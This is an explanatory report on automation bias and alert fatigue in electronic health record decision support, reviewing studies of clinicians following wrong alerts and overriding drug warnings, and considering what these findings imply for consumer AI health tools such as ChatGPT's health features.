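# Automation bias in health record decision support and what it implies for consumer AI health tools

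## What are decision support, automation bias and alert fatigue?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician warnings, reminders or recommendations about a particular patient. It usually runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians keep patients' records and order drugs, tests and treatment. For example, it may warn a doctor who prescribes a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. Over decades of studies, researchers have found that clinicians sometimes follow the software when it is wrong, or miss a problem because no warning appeared. They call this automation bias. Clinicians also dismiss most of the warnings they get, which researchers often attribute to alert fatigue.

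People without medical training now also get health advice from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, without a clinician reviewing it first. There is much less research on how they respond to this advice than on how clinicians respond to decision support.

### One prescription in a hospital

In an invented but ordinary case, a 74-year-old woman is in hospital with a urinary infection. She takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, because of an irregular heartbeat. Her doctor opens her record, picks the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole from a menu, and enters the dose and the number of days.

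Before the order goes through, the software runs several checks. It compares the antibiotic with her allergy list and the dose with a permitted range, which may depend on her age, weight and kidney function. It then looks up the antibiotic and each drug she already takes in a table of known interactions. It finds a match, because this antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin and could make her bleed. These checks are mostly simple rules that run on stored data, and they fail when the data are wrong. If nobody had entered warfarin on her medication list, the doctor would have seen no alert.

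In this case warfarin is on the list, so a box opens on the screen. This is an interruptive alert, which stops the user's work until the user responds. The doctor can cancel the order, choose another antibiotic, or override the alert, which means dismissing it and continuing with the original order, often after picking a reason from a list. Overriding may be sensible if the doctor already plans to test the patient's clotting every day and adjust the warfarin. A hard stop is an interruptive alert that blocks the action altogether or until someone else approves it.

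The order then goes to a pharmacist, who checks it against the record and can call the doctor. On the ward, a nurse confirms the patient's identity, in many hospitals by scanning barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug, and then gives her the tablet. The nurse may notice bruises, or the patient may mention that she reacted badly to the same antibiotic last year. A mistake in the doctor's order therefore has to get past at least two more people, although each may assume that someone earlier has already checked.

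### Automation bias and complacency

The terms for what can go wrong at that screen come from aviation. As computers in airliners took over calculating routes and diagnosing faults, psychologists began to ask what pilots did when the computers failed. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define automation bias as using a computer's cues as a "heuristic replacement", or mental shortcut, instead of staying alert and searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. The researchers had pilots fly scenarios that gave them opportunities to make such errors.

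Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system. For example, if the woman's record contains another patient's allergy, her doctor might switch to a less suitable antibiotic without asking her about the allergy. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If warfarin is missing from her medication list, the doctor might assume the prescription is safe because no alert appeared.

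*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how easily both errors arise. In a desktop flight simulation, eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and displayed instructions. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail but that all the other instruments were always accurate.

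The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had never had one missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid displayed a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Verification, which means checking the system's output against independent information before acting on it, would have required only a glance across the screen.

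The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 in the group without it, because the aid was usually right and helped them when it was. A system can therefore be worth having even if its users show automation bias. The bias appears in the minority of cases where the system fails, so an average score can hide it.

The reason for this behavior is harder to establish. People may never look at the other evidence, or they may look at it and give it too little weight. Skitka designed further studies to separate these explanations. The distinction matters because putting the contrary evidence in plain view should help people who did not look, but may do little for people who looked and discounted it. The simulator experiment measured the students' button presses, joystick tracking and questionnaire answers. None of these shows whether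 a student looked at the gauges before following a wrong instruction, so a failure to check can only be inferred from their errors.

Complacency, a related concept, is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. The review also offered a single model for complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated separately. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* applies the idea of complacency to clinicians, who are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is nearly over. All of these conditions occur daily on a hospital ward. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues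 studied the bias in the same task that the woman's doctor performs.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines the term more broadly, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, without reference to how the person reached the decision. The narrower definition is more useful here because it excludes someone who checks as well as they can, finds nothing wrong and accepts bad advice. That person's error comes from a lack of knowledge or good evidence, and a reminder to be careful would not have prevented it.

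### Override and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the opposite failure to automation bias. Clinicians respond less and less to alerts, which researchers attribute to the alerts' number, repetition or irrelevance. Hospitals can use EHR logs to calculate the override rate, which is the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. Alert fatigue is an explanation for overrides, but the logs alone cannot confirm it.

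If the woman's doctor has seen the warfarin warning forty times this month, nearly always for patients whose clotting was already being closely monitored, the doctor may dismiss the next one without reading it. A colleague might read the same warning, order a blood test and then prescribe the antibiotic anyway. Both responses appear in the log as overrides, but only the first is a case of alert fatigue. Even that one may do no harm if this patient's clotting is also being monitored.

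### Trust and reliance

Clinicians' trust in their software can differ from their reliance on it, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Skitka's students underestimated their aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when both figures were actually 94%. A low opinion of a system evidently gives limited protection against its mistakes, and a survey about trust is weak evidence of what people will do.

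Whether reliance is a good thing depends on whether the advice is right:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" of automation and used "disuse" for not using automation. Commission errors belong in the top right cell. Omission errors also fit there if the absence of an alert counts as advice to go ahead.

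Researchers need to measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately because reducing one can increase the other. A doctor could avoid over-reliance by dismissing every alert, or under-reliance by obeying every alert, without judging whether any of them was right. An experiment that shows people only wrong advice cannot distinguish participants who spot errors from those who distrust all advice. A warning label that makes users reject more bad advice may also make them reject good advice.

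### Consumer AI health tools in late 2026

A consumer AI health tool is an AI assistant or app that gives health information or advice to the public with no clinician in between. People mostly use general-purpose chatbots for this. Among US consumers who use AI for health information, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini, according to a January 2026 survey that the market research firm EMARKETER cites in *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*.

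In January 2026, OpenAI announced a separate health space within ChatGPT (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). A limited group of users got access, but more than 70% of their health conversations took place in ordinary chats. On July 23, OpenAI therefore opened a version that works across all of a user's conversations (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Adults in the United States, on free and paid plans, can connect data from Apple Health and medical records from supported hospital systems. ChatGPT can then compare a new lab result with earlier ones, explain a doctor's note in plain language, or take an injury into account when the user asks for weekend plans.

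By default, ChatGPT shows a permission prompt before it uses connected records, unless the user has chosen to always allow access. These prompts resemble interruptive alerts, but they protect privacy and do not affect whether the answer is correct. On accuracy, OpenAI cites extensive testing by physicians, acknowledges that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and encourages people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. It also warns that connected records may be out of date, for instance by listing a medication the patient has stopped taking. The same problem could cause the interaction check in the hospital to fail. The legal setting differs from the hospital's because HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, does not cover consumer health apps (Fortune, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*, 2026).

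The form of the advice has also changed. An EHR alert is a short message about one order that appears whether or not the doctor wants it, while an assistant answers a user's question in paragraphs of fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

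OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. That figure includes people who aren't seeking medical advice. OpenAI's examples of health-related questions include building a healthier routine, and Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported up to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance alone.

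Surveys come closer to that. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI for information or advice about their physical or mental health in the past year. In June the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults about eight health reasons for using chatbots, and 34% used them for at least one (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The questions differed and KFF's margin of error is three points, so the higher figure in June is not evidence that use grew. In Pew's survey, use was highest among the young, at 44% of adults under 30 compared with 17% of those 65 and over.

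A quarter of all adults told Pew that they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 20% said they use them to understand lab results. In Pew's survey 15% use AI to help decide whether to see a doctor, as do 16% in KFF's. That decision is a form of triage, the judgment of how urgently a person needs care. Under-triage is advice that is not urgent enough, and over-triage is advice that is too urgent. Under-triage is particularly dangerous for someone at home, because it can keep them from seeing the clinician who would have noticed the mistake.

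In KFF's poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health followed up with a professional. Some of the rest may have been unable to afford a visit, since 19% of users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI. A later KFF poll found that most AI users are confident they can tell true health information from false, but few take steps to validate it. These polls do not measure over-reliance, because they did not record whether the AI's advice was right, and a person correctly advised to rest at home does not need to see a doctor.

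Among people who use AI for physical health, 69% trust it at least a fair amount for reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who do not. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Pew's October report on the June survey, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found that Americans are generally open to AI in medical tasks but largely do not want it to operate without human oversight. A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home has no oversight unless they arrange it themselves.

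Suppose the woman with the urinary infection had never gone to hospital, and instead asked an AI assistant whether she could take some of the same antibiotic left over from last year. If she forgets to mention warfarin, or the answer leaves out the risk of bleeding, no pharmacist or nurse will catch the omission, because there is no order for them to check. She has no medical training to help her notice it and, unlike Skitka's students, no accurate gauges to compare with the advice. But she has only one patient to think about, plenty of time and no stream of irrelevant alerts. Applying findings about clinicians to her is therefore only an inference until someone tests them on people without medical training.

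## How often do clinicians follow wrong computer advice, and why?

Clinicians make more wrong decisions when software gives them wrong advice than when it gives them none. For the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), Goddard searched nearly 14,000 papers for evidence of this effect and found 74 relevant studies, including 30 from healthcare and 26 from aviation. Only four of the healthcare studies were good enough and similar enough to pool. Goddard also published this systematic review with Roudsari and Wyatt.

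In three of those four trials, physicians interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, either with a wrong computer reading or with none. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions. Participants who saw the faulty computer output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those who did not. After weighting the trials, Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). The ECG trials account for 87% of the weight, so the estimate may not hold for prescribing alerts.

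People often make the same mistake as the software without its help, so studies need to include unaided clinicians to avoid counting all such mistakes as over-reliance. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' diagnoses matched a wrong AI suggestion in 57% of the 51 consultations where they could see it and 40% of the 47 where the researchers had hidden it. With so few consultations, the difference was not statistically significant.

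### Dropping a right answer

A stricter test is whether clinicians who already had the right answer gave it up after consulting the software. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, recruited 216 internists, residents and fourth-year medical students. Each listed possible diagnoses for nine difficult cases drawn from real patients, first alone and then with one of two diagnostic programs, which returned a ranked list of diseases based on the findings the user entered.

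After using the software, participants dropped the right diagnosis from their lists in 117 cases (6.0%) and added it in 232 (12.0%). The share of lists that contained it rose from 39.5% to 45.4%. Friedman and colleagues had no group that reconsidered the cases without software, so some of the losses may have come from reconsidering the case rather than from the software. In three similar studies in Goddard's review, clinicians gave up a right answer in 7%, 8% and 11% of cases.

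These rates look low partly because they count every case, including those where the advice was right. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 general practitioners (GPs) each chose a prescription for 20 invented patients, saw a computer's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was wrong for 30% of the patients. The GPs switched from a right answer to a wrong one 27 times, which is 5.2% of all 520 decisions but 17.3% of the 156 with wrong advice. About half of the GPs' first answers were already wrong, so those cases could not count as switches from right to wrong. When GPs had the right answer and then saw wrong advice, they probably switched closer to a third of the time.

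The GPs' accuracy still rose from 50.4% to 58.3% with the software, but they showed little ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Of the 95 switches that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, 28% were for the worse, almost exactly the share expected if the GPs had accepted advice regardless of its quality. They apparently improved because the computer was right more often than they were.

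### The e-prescribing experiment

The programs in these diagnostic studies and pooled trials did not interrupt users. Lyell and colleagues tested alerts that open on the screen, like the one in the warfarin example. The participants were 120 students in the last two years of medical school in Australia, who would soon be prescribing as junior doctors.

Each student used a simulated e-prescribing system to order drugs for nine invented patients. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated most of these errors as serious and one as potentially lethal. Students were told to prescribe every drug except those that contained an error. At any time, they could open a standard drug reference in the system, which had the information they needed to identify the dangerous drug.

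Each student worked through three scenarios in each of three conditions. Correct decision support showed an alert only for the dangerous drug. Incorrect support showed no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. The control condition had no decision support, and the researchers told students so and advised them to use the reference.

| Error, as a share of scenarios | No decision support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
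|---|---|---|---|
| **Omission:** failed to detect the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| **Commission:** left out the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students working alone missed about half of the dangerous drugs, so correct alerts helped them a lot. Incorrect support increased their omission errors by 29 percentage points and their commission errors by 57, compared with working alone.

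The omission result is especially informative because no alert appeared for the dangerous drug in either the control or the incorrect condition, but only students in the incorrect condition believed the software was checking. The false alert may also have contributed by drawing their attention to the wrong drug. The researchers always combined the missing alert with the false one, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

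Some students also ignored good advice. The 8.3% of omission errors under correct support came from students who overrode a true alert, often because the patient regularly took the drug or needed it for a particular condition. Students who overrode false alerts were more likely to write that the drug reference listed no such problem. The same group therefore both over-relied and under-relied on the same system within one session.

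### Why people follow wrong advice

Mosier and Skitka define automation bias as a mental shortcut. If they are right, people should check less when they have decision support. Skitka's simulator could not show whether they did, but the e-prescribing system logged every visit to the drug reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed those logs for the scenarios without interruptions.

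When students used the reference, they spent about 34% of their time on it with no decision support, 27% with incorrect support and 18% with correct support. Fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous drug with incorrect support than with none, and those who did not open it were more likely to miss the error. Every student worked under every condition, in random order, so this is good evidence that decision support causes people to check less. The evidence that checking less causes more errors is weaker, because careful students may both check more and make fewer mistakes for other reasons.

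Reduced checking is only part of the explanation. Of the students who opened the reference entry that contradicted a false alert, 46% still left out the safe drug. Others missed a dangerous drug after opening the entry that would have shown the danger. Evidently, people can also look at the right information without taking it in. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera also cite their earlier finding that students who made omission errors had lower cognitive load than those who did not. This is more consistent with taking a shortcut than with being overloaded, although the researchers found no such difference for commission errors.

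Divided attention is a second possible explanation. The medical students showed automation bias even though they had one task and no time limit, contrary to the prevailing view in aviation research that the bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and colleagues also interrupted some scenarios with a dose calculation that students had to complete before continuing. The interruptions had no detectable effect on errors. That isn't strong evidence about a busy ward, because the half-finished order stayed on the screen and students could see where they had stopped.

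The evidence on workload and task complexity is mixed. Some studies in Goddard's review linked heavier workloads to more reliance on automation, but another found that harder trials made people inspect the data more closely. In Goddard's experiment, harder cases lowered the GPs' confidence and accuracy but did not make them switch from right to wrong answers significantly more often. In the e-prescribing experiment, students had to prescribe eight drugs in complex scenarios instead of three, and consider 17 pieces of information instead of six. They spent a smaller share of their time on the reference in complex scenarios, but made no more automation bias errors. The test may have been too weak to show an effect, since students without decision support missed dangerous drugs about equally often in simple and complex scenarios.

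Lyell and Coiera proposed in a separate review that automation bias depends mainly on verification complexity, or how hard it is to check that the software is right. To confirm that an interaction checker was right to give no alert, a doctor must compare each drug with every other drug and with the patient's conditions, allergies and test results, whereas confirming a gauge reading takes one glance. This could explain why researchers have found automation bias in some single tasks but not others. It remains a hypothesis, because errors did not differ when the e-prescribing experiment varied the amount of information to check. Easy verification also does not fully prevent automation bias, since Skitka's students followed most wrong instructions even though accurate gauges were on the same screen.

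The last explanation is that people weigh their trust in the computer against confidence in their own judgment. Goddard's review cites a study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which physicians diagnosing skin lesions were more likely to accept a computer's advice when they were less sure of their own diagnosis. The GPs were also less confident in the decisions they went on to change (an average of 3.76 on a six-point scale) than in those they kept (4.5). GPs who trusted the simulated software changed more answers than those who distrusted it, but trust in decision support in general made no difference.

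Most of this evidence is about clinicians changing their answers, which is often the right thing to do. The GPs who trusted the software switched from right to wrong answers more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The GPs also rated their trust after the session, so following the advice may have influenced their ratings. Four GPs called the software unreliable, yet all four changed some answers after seeing its advice, and two gave up at least one right answer.

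Of the explanations for following wrong advice, reduced checking has the firmest support from experiments with clinicians or clinicians in training. People with low self-confidence are more likely to change an answer, but it's less clear that they are more likely to be misled. Divided attention and workload may well matter on a ward, but the clinical experiments have not shown that they do.

### Does experience help?

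Experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better, though not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. These drops are measured against readings with right suggestions, not unaided readings, so they overstate the harm from wrong suggestions if the right ones improved accuracy.

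The effects are smaller when measured against people's own first answers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting radiographic images, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. Correct feedback raised it by about 13 points both overall and among students.

Experience can also make people too resistant to advice. Goddard's more experienced GPs changed fewer answers, but their final prescriptions were no more accurate than their less experienced colleagues'. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though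 the AI agreed with it.

Experienced doctors sometimes benefit from computer advice at least as much as less experienced ones. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points when looking for subtle cases of collapsed lung.

Familiarity with the software may have the opposite effect from clinical experience. Goddard's review includes a study by Bailey in which people with more experience of an automated system monitored it less well. A new doctor may accept wrong advice because of limited medical knowledge, but even a veteran may stop checking a program that has been right for years.

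### Training, warnings and accountability

Lyell and colleagues told the e-prescribing students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the drug reference. They also told the students which source to believe if the two disagreed. The students still acted on false alerts in 64% of the scenarios that contained one, so the warning did not solve the problem. The experiment cannot show whether the error rate would have been higher without the warning, because every student received it.

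Most tests of other countermeasures come from aviation, and the results for training conflict. *Check the box!*, a paper about AI in recruitment, describes a flight simulation in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system performed better than a control group. Goddard also found some evidence that training reduces errors, particularly commission errors, but cites a 2001 study by Mosier and colleagues that implied training had no effect. That study also tested prompts to verify, which Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera count among the measures that have failed.

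Holding people personally accountable has worked somewhat better. Two studies in Goddard's review found that people became more vigilant and made fewer errors when researchers held them accountable for their decisions. In a third, an aviation study, imposing accountability made no difference, although participants who already felt accountable made fewer errors. Those participants may simply have been more conscientious. It is unclear how much extra accountability would help in a hospital, where doctors are already responsible for what they prescribe.

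Adding a second person does not necessarily reduce automation bias. *Check the box!* describes a simulation in which crews who made decisions together were as prone to it as individuals. Hospital pharmacists differ from these crews because they check doctors' orders separately.

All of these measures require users to be more vigilant, which takes time. A doctor who verified every prescription against a drug reference would lose much of the benefit of the software's checks. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera therefore consider universal checking impractical and advise it mainly for unfamiliar drugs, unfamiliar problems and cases where the clinician already suspects an error. But automation bias also produces errors when the clinician suspects nothing. Changes to the alerts themselves, which a later section covers, do not depend on the clinician suspecting an error.

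### From simulation to practice

Most of this evidence comes from invented or reconstructed cases, often with students. Clinicians might be more careful when their mistakes could harm a patient, which was impossible in these experiments. Experienced prescribers also know more about drugs than medical students, and the mammography results suggest that they would make fewer of these errors. However, the e-prescribing students had no deadlines and no other patients waiting, so they could check the advice more easily than most doctors can.

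Some evidence suggests that the bias occurs with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. The study had no comparison group, so clinicians might have made some of those mistakes anyway, but it shows that wrong computer readings can go uncorrected and affect treatment.

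The exact percentages from the laboratory do not carry over to hospitals because the software in these experiments was wrong unusually often, for example in 30% of Goddard's scenarios and in half of the e-prescribing scenarios with decision support. A more reliable product gives clinicians fewer chances to follow wrong advice, but it may also make them less likely to notice it, since Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that highly accurate automation increases automation bias.

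A stronger objection is that decision support usually improves performance overall, as it did for Friedman's participants and Goddard's GPs. The e-prescribing results allow a rough estimate of how often the software must be right for this to happen. Students made an average of 0.99 prescribing errors of all kinds per scenario without support, 0.39 with correct support and 1.68 with incorrect support. At those rates, software that was right in about 54% of scenarios would leave the total number of errors unchanged, and more accurate software would reduce it. This estimate assumes that students would behave the same way however reliable the software was, and it gives a missed lethal prescription the same weight as a safe drug left off the list.

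## Why do clinicians dismiss most alerts, and how often are they right to?

Clinicians override most drug alerts in nearly every hospital and clinic where researchers have counted. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In a University of Washington study, *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014), doctors overrode 2,280 of the 2,455 alerts they saw over four days (93%). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

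The bottom of the first range is doubtful. Poly and colleagues give a rate of 46.2% for an inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, who themselves report 73.3%. Another study in the review found a rate of 46%, but only for hospital alerts about drugs that matched a recorded anaphylactic reaction.

Studies also count overrides differently. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports override rates from 55% to 98% in 34 studies and suggests inconsistent definitions as one reason for the spread. Two of the studies it lists appear to cover the same 24,849 alerts, yet one gives a rate of 55% and the other 60%. Logs can also miss overrides when physicians change an order after an alert and later enter the original again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many physicians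 did this, so it counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

### Were the overrides justified?

To find out whether clinicians were right, researchers take a sample of overrides and ask pharmacists or doctors to review the patients' charts using criteria written in advance. For example, reviewers may accept an override if the patient has already taken the drug without trouble.

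*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, drug interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers judged about 60% of these overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert. The table compares these results with those of a later study in six Boston intensive care units. Poly and colleagues include the later study in their review.

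| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate, Nanji and colleagues | Overrides judged appropriate, intensive care study |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% | not studied |
| Allergy | 96.5% | 83.4% |
| Cheaper or preferred drug on the hospital's list | 82.5% | not studied |
| Drug interaction | 62% | 82% |
| Dose | not reported | 43.9% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% | 87.5% |

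The two figures for kidney alerts differ so much because the alerts were different. Those in Nanji's hospital suggested another drug for a patient with weak kidneys, and clinicians were nearly always wrong to refuse. In the intensive care units, about half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned potassium or magnesium, and the researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. In outpatient clinics, Cho, Slight and colleagues judged only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides of kidney alerts appropriate (*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 2014).

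Clinicians are usually right to override allergy alerts, often because the alerts are wrong. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) analysed more than 150,000 allergy alerts in one healthcare system. Clinicians overrode 81% in hospital and 77% in outpatient clinics, and reviewers agreed with over 96% of the overrides. In the intensive care study, doctors overrode 99 alerts about an allergy to acetaminophen (paracetamol), but only 10 of these came from a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The others came from an allergy to a combination product, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, and the software could not identify which ingredient had caused the reaction. Interaction alerts had similar flaws. When a doctor replaced one blood thinner with another, the software often treated both as active and warned against giving them together.

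Interaction alerts are harder to sum up because the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. The 0% figure comes from only 15 overrides in which the doctor had dismissed the alert as inaccurate. A larger study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), sampled 496 overrides in primary care, where the system's managers had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage, or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to excess serotonin. The sample covered only the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so it may not represent their colleagues.

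Reviewers usually agreed closely, which means that they applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria may still have been wrong, and the charts may have left out things the doctor knew. A chart also can't show whether the doctor read the alert, so a trivial warning dismissed unread still counts as an appropriate override. These percentages therefore depend on the quality of the alerts as much as on the clinicians' judgment. They also come from few places. Of the 34 studies that Villa Zapata and colleagues list, 14 took place entirely in Massachusetts.

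### Why most alerts can be false

Even fairly accurate software produces mostly false alerts when dangerous orders are rare. Suppose clinicians enter 10,000 orders, of which 100 are dangerous. If the software catches 90% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, it produces 90 correct alerts and 990 false ones.

| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
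| **No alert** | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts (8.3%) point to a real danger. Because safe orders outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, wrongly flagging 10% of the safe orders produces far more alerts than correctly flagging 90% of the dangerous ones.

A clinician who overrode every alert in this example would be right 92% of the time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues suggest in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that clinicians may be showing probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as responding has been useful. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* uses an older name, the "cry-wolf phenomenon", for the loss of sensitivity that irrelevant alerts are thought to cause.

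The 90 real alerts look much like the 990 false ones. Two hypothetical doctors each see all 1,080 alerts and override 990 of them. The first reads every alert, overrides only the false ones and stops all 90 dangerous orders. The second overrides 990 at random and stops seven or eight dangerous orders on average. Both have an override rate of 91.7% in the hospital's log.

Alerts can still be useful when most of them are false. In the example, 8.3% of flagged orders are dangerous, compared with 0.11% of unflagged ones, so flagged orders are about 74 times as likely to cause harm. A doctor has to read 12 alerts to find one real danger. If each alert takes a few seconds, that is little effort to prevent a fatal bleed, but a lot to prevent mild nausea. The doctor can judge this only by reading enough of the alert to see what it is about. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on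 drug tolerance assertions*, a paper from January 2026, describes how false alerts can turn overriding into a habit, so that clinicians also overlook the true ones. In an overdose at the University of California, San Francisco, which a later section describes, a doctor and a pharmacist both dismissed alerts about the dose.

Even if the software caught all 100 dangerous orders, the share of real alerts would rise only to 9.2%. Cutting false alarms from 10% of safe orders to 1% would instead raise it to 48%. The next section covers hospitals' attempts to reduce false alarms, along with tiered alerts and hard stops, which reserve the strongest interruption for the worst dangers.

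### Promises to monitor

Many clinicians who override an alert do not dispute it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital, of which physicians overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons they selected were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Judging by these reasons, physicians accepted the warning but kept the drug in about 60% of overrides.

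These may be good decisions. Doctors often have to combine drugs that interact, and the proper response is a blood test or a lower dose. But closing the alert does not order the test. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, point out that a clinician who promises future action must take an additional step after the alert has gone. They also found override reasons that deferred to another person, who often cannot see the reason in the record. The doctor of the woman on warfarin could choose "will monitor" in good faith and then forget the blood test.

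Poly and colleagues found no confirmation that physicians who overrode alerts were aware of the potential harm or had monitored their patients. Physicians may also just pick the reason that closes the alert fastest. In the intensive care study, where interaction alerts did not require a reason, doctors gave one for only 28% of overrides, and two-thirds of those reasons were "will monitor". Stated reasons are therefore hard to use as evidence of alert fatigue, and O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that they offer limited insight into it.

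### Harm after an override

The most worrying results concern the most dangerous drug combinations. Researchers at an academic health centre in Massachusetts studied a year of high-priority drug interaction alerts in a newly installed EHR. Clinicians overrode 15,318 of 16,011 alerts (95.7%), including 87.3% of those for the most severe interactions, which the organisation had previously designated as hard stops. Reviewers checked all 193 overrides of these most severe alerts and judged one appropriate (0.5%). In a sample of 371 other overrides, they judged 68.7% appropriate.

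The study's overall figure of 45.4% understates how often overrides were appropriate, because the most severe overrides made up a third of the sample but only about 1% of all overrides. Weighting the most severe overrides and the rest by their actual shares gives roughly 68%. Even so, the most severe overrides were almost never appropriate.

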